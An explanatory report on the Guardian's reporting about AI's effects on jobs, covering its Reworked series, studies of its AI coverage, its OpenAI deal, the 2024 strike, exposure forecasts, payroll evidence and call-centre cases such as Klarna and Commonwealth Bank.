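# The Guardian's reporting on AI's impact on jobs and workers

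## How the Guardian covers AI and work, and its own stake in the subject

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper, founded in 1821 as the Manchester Guardian, with editions in the United States and Australia. Its coverage of AI and work includes job forecasts, call centres, creative work, trade unions, and the contract workers who label the data used to train AI systems. The paper has no private proprietor. It belongs to the Scott Trust, which, according to Social Europe, dates from 1936 and exists to protect the Guardian and liberal journalism. Voluntary payments from readers help keep its website free. The media scholars Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) argue in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* that this form of ownership helps the paper move cautiously with AI in its own newsroom.

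The Guardian has a stake in the subject because it employs hundreds of journalists, some of whose tasks AI can now do, and licenses its articles to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. This account is based on other people's descriptions of selected Guardian stories and on the documents behind those stories, not on a count of the paper's archive.

### Tasks and jobs

A job consists of many tasks. A reporter interviews people, transcribes the recordings, reads documents, writes, and discusses the headline with an editor. Software that transcribes the interviews takes over one of these tasks, and may free an hour for other work while leaving the job much the same. So a forecast such as the International Monetary Fund's, which estimates how far AI could do or assist with the tasks in a job, is not a count of redundancies.

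Displacement is the loss of a job or paid work because a machine now does the tasks. This includes freelance illustrators who lose commissions this way, though they don't appear in redundancy figures because they have no job to lose. Augmentation is the use of AI to help a worker who stays in the job. The same tool can do both. If it lets four subeditors do the work of five, it augments four of them and may displace the fifth.

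Algorithmic management, the use of software to schedule, monitor, rate or discipline workers, can change people's working lives without eliminating their jobs. Newspapers have their own disputes about it. According to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*, the NewsGuild of New York, a journalists' union, accused the New York Times of using AI to monitor the performance of unionised staff in breach of their contract. A Times spokesperson objected to the union's grievance.

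### The Reworked series

In February 2026 the Guardian launched Reworked, a year-long, US-led series on AI, work and power. Its editor is Samantha Oltman, the Guardian's AI and work editor and former editor-in-chief of the technology site Recode. InPublishing's *The Guardian launches year-long reporting initiative exploring AI, work and power* lists planned subjects including Amazon warehouses, hospitals, Hollywood writers' rooms, offices and docks. Much of the list concerns algorithmic management, such as the use of AI in scheduling, disciplinary procedures, pay and promotion.

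The Guardian presented the series as a challenge to a public argument with only two sides, one expecting mass joblessness and the other little or no threat. Oltman objects that both sides treat AI as a force moving on its own terms, when employers, executives and lawmakers decide how to use it. A reporter can therefore ask who chose a workplace's scheduling system and whom it was meant to benefit.

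The Guardian promised to centre the series on workers rather than technology executives and "abstract forecasts". A warehouse worker's testimony can show how a rating system operates on one site, which no forecast can do, but readers still need statistics to know how many warehouses use such a system, whether warehouse employment is rising or falling, and whether mass joblessness is coming.

Part of the series' funding comes from theguardian.org, a US charity that supports independent journalism, in partnership with the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Guardian states that all its reporting remains editorially independent. According to the announcement, the charity's executive director, Nicole Kotzen, is also the Guardian's senior vice-president of development. The Omidyar Network's president, Michele Jawando, is quoted there describing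 AI as fundamentally a matter of power and of who gets to decide, which is very close to the question behind the series. Neither fact is evidence of interference. Funders tend to back projects they already agree with, so they are more likely to influence which subjects get a year of reporting than how those subjects are covered.

### What researchers have measured

Academic work on the Guardian's AI coverage predates Reworked and mostly concerns AI in general. In one study, researchers collected 3,098 articles that the Guardian, the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. A program grouped the articles into 14 clusters by their distinctive words, and the researchers labelled each cluster as a "frame", meaning the aspect of the subject that a story emphasises. One frame, "Automation of Labour", was relatively recent and covered the economic pros and cons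 of the technology. Other frames covered weapons, healthcare, games and self-driving vehicles.

The same researchers scored the tone of each article by how close its vocabulary was to lists of positive and negative words. The averages were −0.15 for the New York Times, −0.02 for the Guardian, 0.08 for Wired and 0.32 for Gizmodo. The researchers suggested that the two newspapers' progressive politics might explain their more critical outlook.

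The Guardian's average tone score is almost exactly neutral, and tone varied far more within each outlet than between outlets, with standard deviations of 0.81 to 1.2 within outlets. The gap between the Guardian and Wired is about a tenth of that spread. The differences between outlets are statistically significant, as small differences easily can be with some 3,000 articles, but the test figures imply that outlet accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in tone. The scores also combine all kinds of AI stories, so they cannot show whether the Guardian was gloomy about jobs in particular.

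Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied headlines instead, and measured "AI anxiety" rather than whether the news was good or bad. By "AI anxiety" they mean the unease that comes from presenting AI as a kind of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of the people who build it. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and combined nine features of each headline into one index. Some features concern meaning, such as whether AI is the grammatical subject of a human action, or whether the headline raises the prospect of machines making people obsolete. Others concern style, such as pronouns, readability and markers of the future or of uncertainty.

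The Guardian had one of the three highest scores among the ten papers, along with the Manchester Evening News and the New York Times. Its score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT appeared, while that of the regional papers as a group rose by 61.41%. Sanguinetti and Palomo link the fall to the Guardian's steadier coverage beforehand, since coverage mostly became more anxious at papers that suddenly took up the subject. They attribute the Guardian's high score to an international readership and efforts to attract clicks, with fewer named people and places, more questions, more direct addresses to the reader, and more critical opinion pieces by well-known writers.

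A good part of the score therefore measures how the Guardian writes headlines. A headline asking readers whether a chatbot will take their job would rate as anxious even if the article calmly concluded that it probably won't. The index is also imprecise, because its nine components are only moderately consistent with one another (the reliability coefficient is 0.587, and researchers usually hope for 0.7 or more). The 6% fall is measured against just 54 Guardian headlines from before ChatGPT, which is a small sample. The high ranking is some evidence that the Guardian's house style plays on uncertainty, but weak evidence about the accuracy of its reporting.

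A third study bears more directly on Reworked because it examines whose interpretations of AI appear in newspapers. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied eight newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, including the print Guardian, between November 2020 and November 2022. Trained coders recorded who put forward each interpretation. Journalists supplied 62.6%, business voices 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Ordinary citizens and interest groups supplied only a marginal share.

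If trade unions count as interest groups, as seems natural, workers barely figured in the newspaper debate about AI in the two years before ChatGPT. That would support Oltman's case for starting from workers' experience. But Zai and colleagues pooled the eight newspapers rather than comparing them, so the Guardian may have quoted workers more or less often than the others. When they repeated the analysis with software, politicians' share jumped to 32.8%, largely because the program counted people as speaking when an article only named them.

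All three samples end by May 2023, so they exclude the Guardian's coverage since AI became an everyday workplace tool. None of them isolates the paper's coverage of work.

### The OpenAI partnership

On 14 February 2025 Guardian Media Group, which publishes the paper, announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) made public, ChatGPT users receive extended summaries of Guardian journalism, with attribution and links. The Guardian would roll out ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, across its business to develop tools for readers and for its own operations. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also pays cash.

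The links mattered to the Guardian, whose finance chief, Keith Underwood, spoke of the deal as a way to reach new audiences. The trade publication Press Gazette tested the service and got mixed results. A request to summarise the day's Guardian news produced 260 words with no link to the paper, while a question about one exclusive story produced 140 words with a small link at the bottom. Other publishers, including the New York Times, had instead sued OpenAI over the use of their work.

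The Guardian published a historian's call for readers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, although it is a business partner of OpenAI and might have been expected to go easy on the company. The New World, a British magazine, treated this as hypocrisy. It is at least as good a sign that the partnership did not keep hostile opinion out of the paper, though a guest's polemic is a weaker test than a news investigation would be. The Guardian also lobbies on AI. It helped to found SPUR, a publishers' coalition against the unauthorised use of journalism by AI models, as the consultancy H/Advisors noted. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 news executives and editors, including the Guardian's, called on the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill.

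Waugh (2025), in *Former Guardian blogger alarmed that work included in OpenAI deal*, reported that several freelance contributors were concerned that the Guardian had included their work in its OpenAI deal without consulting or paying them. The one he named, the neuroscientist Dean Burnett, wrote more than 300 pieces for the paper, many of them for a science blog that ended in 2018. Burnett said that ordinary republication at least carries his name and can lead readers to his books, whereas a chatbot absorbs his work and gives him nothing in return. He did not want an AI system to train on it. OpenAI's announcement promised summaries and links but did not mention training.

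A Guardian spokesperson replied that such deals form part of the revenue that supports its journalism, and that for journalists' compensation the company treats content licensed to AI businesses the same as content under all its other agreements. The spokesperson addressed pay but not consent. Burnett had not seen his old contract and suspected that a clause in it might allow the use. If so, the dispute is mainly about whether terms written for syndication should cover AI. Schibsted, a Norwegian media group, gave staff an annual payment of 6,000 kroner (£434) under its own agreement with OpenAI and excluded freelances' work from the deal.

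### The strike and the AI headlines

The sharpest dispute came before the partnership and began over the planned sale of the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to Tortoise Media, a small digital news company. In December 2024, journalists at both papers walked out for four days in protest. Michigan Public put their number at nearly 500 (*Nearly 500 journalists walk out at 'The Guardian' and its sister paper*, 2024). Maher and Tobitt put it at more than 500 and called the walkout the journalists' first strike in 50 years (*On the picket line at Guardian*, 2024). Management said that it respected the right to strike and had a plan to keep publishing online and in print.

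The National Union of Journalists later alleged that AI had been part of that plan. In *Reform needed at the Guardian*, London Freelance Branch's account of a union meeting the following February, Tom Davies reported that managers had used an AI tool called Headline Helper to help put out a skeleton website and newspaper. He said this broke an earlier agreement to consult staff and readers before any rollout of AI. The Islington Tribune's *Battle at liberal journalism’s beacon* reported a further accusation that the editor-in-chief had authorised AI headlines to weaken the strike.

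Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi updated their article to say that management disputes the details. They do not specify which ones, so it is unclear whether the company denies using the tool or only rejects the union's description of what it did.

The critics' accounts also differ. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi describe an allegation that managers used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to *suggest* headlines and to write descriptions of photographs for people who use screen readers. Vogt and Subasinghe, two lawyers who work for labour organisations, write that managers used AI to *generate* the headlines, and that union members found the results "weird". A tool that suggests headlines augments the work of an editor who is still at a desk, but during a strike it also does some of the work that subeditors are withholding. None of these accounts identifies anyone who lost a job to AI, so the episode is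 not displacement as defined above, but the strikers stood to lose bargaining power.

Vogt and Subasinghe think international law should forbid employers from replacing strikers with software. A committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has long held that hiring replacements to break a strike outside essential services seriously violates freedom of association. The two lawyers argue that this rule protects the strike's effect on production, so it should apply whether the replacement is a person or a program. But the committee's rulings concern human replacements, and employers have generally been free to buy labour-saving machines. The lawyers answer that people build and direct these systems, and that automating in retaliation for a strike amounts to punishing the strikers. They acknowledge that no ILO supervisory body has yet considered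 such a case.

At the time of the strike, the Guardian's policy barred the use of generative AI to produce text or images for direct publication except in special circumstances. The paper loosened this policy in March 2026, and staff may now use generative AI for limited purposes, including picture descriptions, transcription and the analysis of parliamentary documents, with human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission. The paper told Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi that its approach is meant to support journalists' expertise and "never replace it". *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* reports that AI training is compulsory for all staff. Storylines, one of the Guardian's products for readers, picks out three narratives from the latest 200 articles on a subject. Digiday reported that the model receives only the headlines and writes only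 three short subtitles, which the paper labels as AI-generated.

So far, no one has publicly traced a Guardian job cut to these tools. *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company planned to add about 55 posts in Britain, the United States and Australia over the following year, in editorial and other departments. The Guardian's American journalists belong to the News Media Guild. The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* describes how several newsroom unions, including the guild, have bargained over AI. None of the unions interviewed for it reported that AI had replaced a member.

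## What forecasts of job exposure measure

In January 2024 economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. They put the share at 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, and said AI might harm about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies. The Guardian set its Reworked series against "abstract forecasts". Figures like the IMF's are easy to misread because they measure job exposure (how far AI could do or assist with a job's tasks), not job losses. AI may replace an exposed worker or make them much more productive.

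### How the IMF economists scored jobs

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) takes its exposure scores from an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The index records how far ten applications of AI overlap with 52 human abilities. An occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities that AI applications match closely. Abilities count for more if they are important to the job and the job demands them at a complex level. Dishwashers score low, while judges and clerical workers both score highly, partly because AI has become good at analysing text.

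The index only ranks occupations against one another. The economists called an occupation "high exposure" if it ranked above the median, so the 40% is the share of the world's workers whose occupations fall in the upper half of the ranking. If AI became twice as good at everything overnight, the ranking would not change and the figure would still be 40%. The index can show that Britain has a larger share of its workers in the upper half than India does, but it doesn't measure how much of anyone's work AI can do.

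The second score is for complementarity, the degree to which AI is likely to support the person in an exposed job instead of replacing them. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) built this score from two kinds of information in O*NET, a database that describes occupations in detail. One is the physical and social setting of the work, including how serious a mistake would be, since people are unlikely to let AI fly a plane or diagnose a disease unsupervised. The other is how much education and training the job requires, on the theory that highly trained workers will find it easier to add AI to their existing skills. Judges therefore score high on complementarity and clerical workers score low.

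For a single measure of vulnerability, the economists lower an occupation's exposure score according to its complementarity:

adjusted exposure = exposure × [1 − (θ − θ_min)]

Here θ is the occupation's complementarity and θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. A job with an exposure of 0.8 and a complementarity 0.3 above the minimum would score 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Clerical jobs are the most vulnerable group on this measure, while professionals and managers score much lower than they do on exposure alone.

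The headline figures come from a cruder method. The economists also split complementarity into high and low at its median, sorted occupations into three groups (high exposure with high complementarity, high exposure with low complementarity, and low exposure) and counted the workers in each. Out of 1,000 jobs in a typical advanced economy, 600 are exposed. Of these, 270 have high complementarity and 330 have low complementarity, hence "about half". AI is more likely to replace people in the 330 than in the 270, but the calculation doesn't estimate how many of the 330 jobs will be lost, or when. Some people in the 270 could also lose their jobs, for instance because they never learn to use the tools.

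The even split holds only for richer countries. In low-income countries 26% of jobs are exposed, 8% with high complementarity and 18% with low complementarity, so more than two-thirds of the exposed jobs are in the more vulnerable group. The figures for poor countries are also the least reliable, because the method assumes that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* allows for differences in tasks and finds that exposure is about 0.8 US standard deviations lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, largely because people with the same occupation do different work. The 26% figure is therefore probably too high.

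Estimates of complementarity also involve a good deal of guesswork. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own judgement to choose the relevant work settings. They also expect complementarity to protect jobs less if AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more, so a job that looked safe in 2023 because nobody would leave it to a machine may not stay safe for long.

### From exposure to inequality

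Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, drew stronger conclusions from the work in a blog post. According to Silicon UK, she wrote that AI could reduce demand for labour in the more vulnerable half of exposed jobs, lowering wages and reducing hiring, and that in extreme cases the jobs could disappear. She expected AI to worsen overall inequality in most scenarios. She also acknowledged that the net effect on the world's jobs was hard to predict, according to Silicon Republic's *More than 40pc of jobs will be affected by AI, says IMF* (2024).

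Predicting greater inequality from an exposure score requires three assumptions that the score does not establish: that employers will adopt the tools, that they will then need fewer people, and that the gains will go mainly to those who are already well off.

Employers may not adopt the tools, or may take years to do so, because they have to buy equipment and reorganise the work. Regulators may also forbid unsupervised AI in some settings. Cazzaniga and colleagues leave the speed and cost of adoption out of their exposure measure. Uncertainty about adoption is a good reason to distrust any date attached to a forecast, but a weaker reason to expect no effect, since early adopters may gain an advantage that pushes their competitors to follow.

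Even an employer who adopts AI may find it handles only part of each job. That protects workers in small teams better than those in large departments, where managers can divide the remaining tasks and stop replacing people who leave.

Demand may grow too. Suppose AI lets every translator do twice as much work, and the price of translation falls. If customers then order three times as much, there is work for 50% more translators. If they order only 50% more, a quarter of the translators are no longer needed. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Employment in the supposedly safer jobs also depends on demand, and Cazzaniga and colleagues note that higher productivity could reduce the demand for some high-complementarity occupations.

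Earlier waves of automation threatened middle earners most, but AI-exposed jobs with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly between low and high earners, and those with high complementarity are more common among high earners. To estimate the effect on income inequality, Cazzaniga and colleagues built a model of the British economy and assumed that AI would cut labour's share of national income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as it fell between 1980 and 2014.

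If AI complements workers only weakly, wage inequality in the model falls, because high earners lose more of their work to machines. If it complements them strongly, low-income workers lose about 2% of their total income while those at the top gain almost 8%. If AI also greatly raises productivity, total income rises for everyone, from 2% at the bottom to almost 14% at the top. Inequality in wealth and capital income rises in all three scenarios, since richer people own most of the assets that become more valuable.

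Georgieva's warning about inequality therefore depends more on who owns capital than on who loses a job. The model leaves out changes in taxes or benefits, which could alter the result considerably. It also fixes the amount of labour workers supply, so displacement shows up in earnings rather than unemployment.

### A British forecast with a number in it

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-of-centre British think tank, published estimates of job losses. According to Silicon UK's *AI Poses 'Jobs Apocalypse', Warns Report*, the Guardian reported in March 2024 that Britain could lose almost 8 million jobs to AI.

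*Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), from the think tank IPPR, describes an analysis that scored 22,000 tasks on whether a person could do them 50% more quickly with AI's help. By this measure, 11% of tasks were exposed to the generative AI already available. The share would rise to 59% in a second wave of adoption, when firms would connect AI to their databases and other software and let it carry out several steps by itself, such as making bookings or placing orders. Unlike the IMF economists' ranking, this measure goes up as AI becomes more capable.

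IPPR then modelled three outcomes for each wave.

| Scenario | First wave: jobs lost | First wave: GDP gain | Second wave: jobs lost | Second wave: GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |
| Central | 545,000 | 3.1% (£64bn a year) | 4.4 million | 6.3% (£144bn a year) |
| Full augmentation | None | 4% (£92bn a year) | None | 13% (£306bn a year) |

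The range from zero to 7.9 million comes from different assumptions about what employers do with the time they save. Somebody still has to do a task that takes a third less time, and the scoring can't predict whether the firm will use the saving to produce more or to employ fewer people. IPPR called the scenarios illustrative, presented them as dependent on policy, and recommended tax incentives for firms that augment jobs instead of eliminating them.

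The Guardian put the largest figure from IPPR's research in its headline, which the OECD's *Up to 8 Million UK Jobs at Risk from AI Automation* (2024) gives as "AI 'apocalypse' could take away almost 8m jobs in UK, says report". IPPR's press release had led with the same figure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that monitors harm from AI, classed the story as a hazard and not an incident because it described no actual job losses. Robson (2024) reported in *AI 'job apocalypse' could displace eight million UK jobs, warns study* that the British government called the research "hugely speculative".

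Silicon UK's account also mixed up the two waves. It compared the worst case for the second wave, 7.9 million jobs lost, with the best case for the first, a gain of £92bn a year. IPPR's best case for the second wave was a gain more than three times as large, so Silicon UK's readers would have thought the trade-off much worse than IPPR did.

### What has happened to employment

The most closely watched test of these forecasts is a Stanford University study of American payrolls, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from January 2021 to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure and follows employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

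They found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. (The sample includes only firms that survived throughout, so it grew faster than the country's workforce as a whole.)

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed jobs by June 2026 and 110 in the rest. The study reports this difference as a gap of 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It opened because firms hired fewer young workers, not because 19% of them lost their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Older workers showed no comparable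 gap.

The study also offers some support for the distinction between displacement and augmentation. Using data from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no such pattern in the second, where workers over 40 did somewhat better. This measure is better evidence than the IMF economists' judgements about which jobs society will protect because it is based on actual chatbot use, though it covers only one company's product.

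AI's contribution to the gap is much less certain. Workers in highly exposed jobs tend to be graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. The researchers found a difference of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9 points and was only marginally significant. That adjustment may go too far, because knowledge from formal education could be what AI replaces best. The researchers treat the two figures as a range.

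Young people's employment in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, boomed during the pandemic and was back to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It has since fallen well below that level, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline.

The most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. ADP's sample also contains too many large firms. The 19% figure may describe young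 office workers at established companies fairly well, but it shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase that summer.

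The two American studies conflict less than they seem to, because young people who can't get a first job in software or customer service may take one in a less exposed occupation and so not be unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed work offset most of the decline, leaving total employment at ages 22 to 25 only about 2% lower. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop may still be much worse off, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure that loss.

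French evidence also suggests that employers are adjusting through hiring. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. They also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

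In a survey that IPPR (2026) published in May, one in 25 British workers said they had already lost work because of AI, and one in five said it was making their job worse. People don't always know why an employer let them go, so the first figure is at best a rough guide to displacement. A count of lost jobs would also leave out the workers who said their job was getting worse.

Forecasts made in 2024 disagreed about how AI would affect young people. Georgieva thought they might find it easier to take advantage of AI, while older workers struggled to adapt. Cazzaniga and colleagues warned that if AI took over junior office jobs, young graduates could lose a route into better ones. IPPR expected firms to hire fewer people for entry-level posts. So far the payroll evidence fits the last two views better, but it covers only the first few years of adoption, and older workers may still struggle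 later.

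## Jobs replaced or changed in call centres and creative work, and how unions responded

Payroll data can show that firms employ fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, but not what happened to any one worker or why. Stories about a named company can sometimes show this, though "replaced by AI" can mean several things. An employer may dismiss people because software now does their work. It may wait for them to leave and not fill their posts, or move them to other work. It may also keep using people for the work but on worse terms, for instance as freelancers without sick pay.

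A fifth possibility is that AI has little to do with the job cuts, and the employer blames the technology for cuts it wanted anyway. Innovation sounds better to customers and politicians than sending jobs to a cheaper country.

Dismissal because of AI is the plainest form of displacement. When a company leaves a post unfilled, no current employee loses a job, but someone outside the company misses out on one, which is the pattern in the American payroll records. Worse pay or conditions may not show up in employment figures. Call centres are a good place to look for all three, because companies adopted chatbots there early and often boasted about the savings.

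### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre operator, plunged. The figure is roughly how many people Klarna would have needed to handle the same enquiries, and it doesn't mean that 700 people lost their jobs.

Klarna's own workforce shrank from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 by 2025, mostly because it left posts unfilled. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* credits those numbers to the Guardian and explains that Klarna froze hiring and did not replace people who left. This is plausible, because Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has put natural turnover at 20% a year, and at that rate a company that hires nobody has 51% of its staff left after three years. Average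 pay for those who stayed rose by nearly 60%.

However, many of the people answering Klarna's customers were never on its payroll. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried a Bloomberg interview with Siemiatkowski, reported that Klarna used "a few thousand" agents employed by other companies. If an outsourcing firm loses Klarna's calls, it may give its agents another client's calls or dismiss them, and neither changes Klarna's headcount. This may be why accounts of the case conflict. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had laid off experienced representatives, whereas the company says staff left through natural turnover.

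In the same interview, in May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. The pilot scheme he announced had only two agents, who worked remotely in what he called "an Uber type of setup", though many outlets treated his comments as a retreat from AI. He hoped that students and people in rural areas would eventually replace the outsourced agents.

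The chatbot's workload meanwhile rose to the equivalent of 800 full-time employees, according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, and later to 853, a figure Computer Weekly attributes to the Guardian. ITPro reported that Siemiatkowski told a London audience that human service would always be "a VIP thing".

It is hard to tell how good the chatbot was. Klarna claimed in early 2025 that customer satisfaction had not dropped, which seems at odds with its chief executive's remark about quality. The software engineer and writer Gergely Orosz tested the bot and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. He told Fortune (2025) that it worked "basically as a filter". The mix of questions may partly explain the discrepancy, because such a bot can satisfy most customers, who have simple questions, and still infuriate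 the few whose payment has gone missing.

In June 2026 a Guardian commentary used Klarna as its main example of how AI may reshape work, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The commentary argued that AI takes over the routine part of a job and employers then give the rest to gig workers, who work on demand and usually lack paid leave, overtime protection or a guaranteed minimum wage. Mary Gray, a Microsoft researcher, said in the commentary that there was no evidence of jobs disappearing, but plenty of evidence that companies will drop full-time employment once they can.

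Klarna is an awkward example of that because the gig workers are meant to replace people who already worked for contractors, not people with secure jobs at Klarna. The change is from outsourced employment to on-demand work. That could still be worse, depending on the new agents' legal status, but Bloomberg called them employees while Fortune called them freelancers. The dangers the commentary took from American gig work, such as losing health insurance, also apply less in Sweden, where people don't depend on an employer for health care.

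The commentary's statistics are also of little help, because they don't isolate the effect of AI. It cited about 60 million Americans doing freelance or contract work, 39% of the workforce, and a projection of 86 million by 2027. The first number includes people who freelance part-time, and reaching the second would take a rise of more than 40% in a short time. The commentary identifies a real risk that job counts miss, but one Swedish pilot scheme can't show how common that risk is.

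### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, planned to cut 90 jobs. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, linked 45 of them to a "voice bot" that the bank had put on its enquiries line in June (*CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*). The bank said the bot was reducing calls. The union's members said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls.

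The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the job cuts. The bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers stay, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

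The union said the bank had used AI "as a cover" for cutting secure jobs (Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*). The bank's admission shows only that it still needed the 45 people. Managers may have used the bot as a pretext, or they may have sincerely overestimated it. Neither side's public statement gave call figures. The distinction made little difference to the workers, but it matters for future cuts. If AI was a pretext, the bank could use it again just as easily, but if managers overestimated the bot, improved software might eventually do what they expected.

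The software did improve, and in August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Commonwealth Bank had shed hundreds of online chat support workers as it built AI into the system, saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'* reproduces part of the article, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. If they are right, the bank's 2025 reversal delayed the replacement of some customer service staff but did not prevent the replacement of others.

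Most of the cuts that the bank announced in 2026 were elsewhere, and AI's part in them is much less clear.

| Announced in 2026 | Roles cut | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 300 | Mostly technology staff, as the bank launched a A$90 million programme to train staff for AI |
| After the February round | About 120 | Henderson mentions six positions directly affected by automation |
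| July | 176 | Technology and engineering; the union alleged the work was going to India, which the bank denied |
| September | 172 | The bank cited "structural and operational" changes; another 232 staff were to move roles |

Coverage of the second round shows how a headline can overstate AI's role. Bloomberg's *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) mentions AI alongside the whole round of cuts in its headline, but its summary ties only six positions to automation. Offshoring is a serious alternative explanation. The Finance Sector Union says that the bank's Indian workforce grew by 21% in one financial year, from 5,630 to 6,788. iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported that the bank rejected the claim that the July cuts were sending jobs overseas. The two causes can also combine, since AI tools may make it easier for a smaller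 or more distant team to do the same work.

By September the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut that year. The bank replied that over 500 people whose roles it had cut had moved to other roles there (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026)). If both figures are right and cover the same people, about half of those whose jobs were cut stayed at the bank.

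In November an Australian parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the four largest banks to explain their job cuts. The banks had dismissed or were planning to dismiss about 6,000 people since September 2025, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The article attributes many of the sector's recent job losses to offshoring or AI, without giving separate figures for each.

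### Salesforce and other large employers

Salesforce, an American software company, illustrates the opposite problem, in which the employer may overstate what AI has done. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 and that AI now handled half of customer conversations. Headlines described this as 4,000 layoffs. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, pointed out that no company filing or press release had confirmed those layoffs and that Benioff had given no clear timeframe.

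Salesforce said it had stopped filling vacant support posts and had moved "hundreds" of employees to sales and other teams (VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025)). An executive later told the BBC that a "very large percentage" of the 4,000 had gone to other jobs (BBC's *Will AI mean the end of call centres?*). These statements are hard to reconcile, because "hundreds" could be at most about a quarter of 4,000. Either the company redeployed many more people after its first statement, or most of the reduction came from departures.

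The executive also put the saving in customer service costs at $100 million. That is $25,000 for each of the 4,000 posts, far less than an American support engineer costs. Perhaps many of the posts were in countries with lower wages, or the cost of the AI offset part of the saving. This is a reason to be wary of counting the 4,000 posts as American salaries saved.

Salesforce also sells Agentforce, the AI system it used, so it has a motive to exaggerate how few people it now needs. But later reports suggest that the cuts were real and spreading. AlgeriaTech, drawing on another site's analysis, reported that cuts in August 2026 had reached engineers and that the company had cut roughly 5,000 or more jobs that year. That figure is third-hand and may include job cuts from ordinary restructuring as well as AI.

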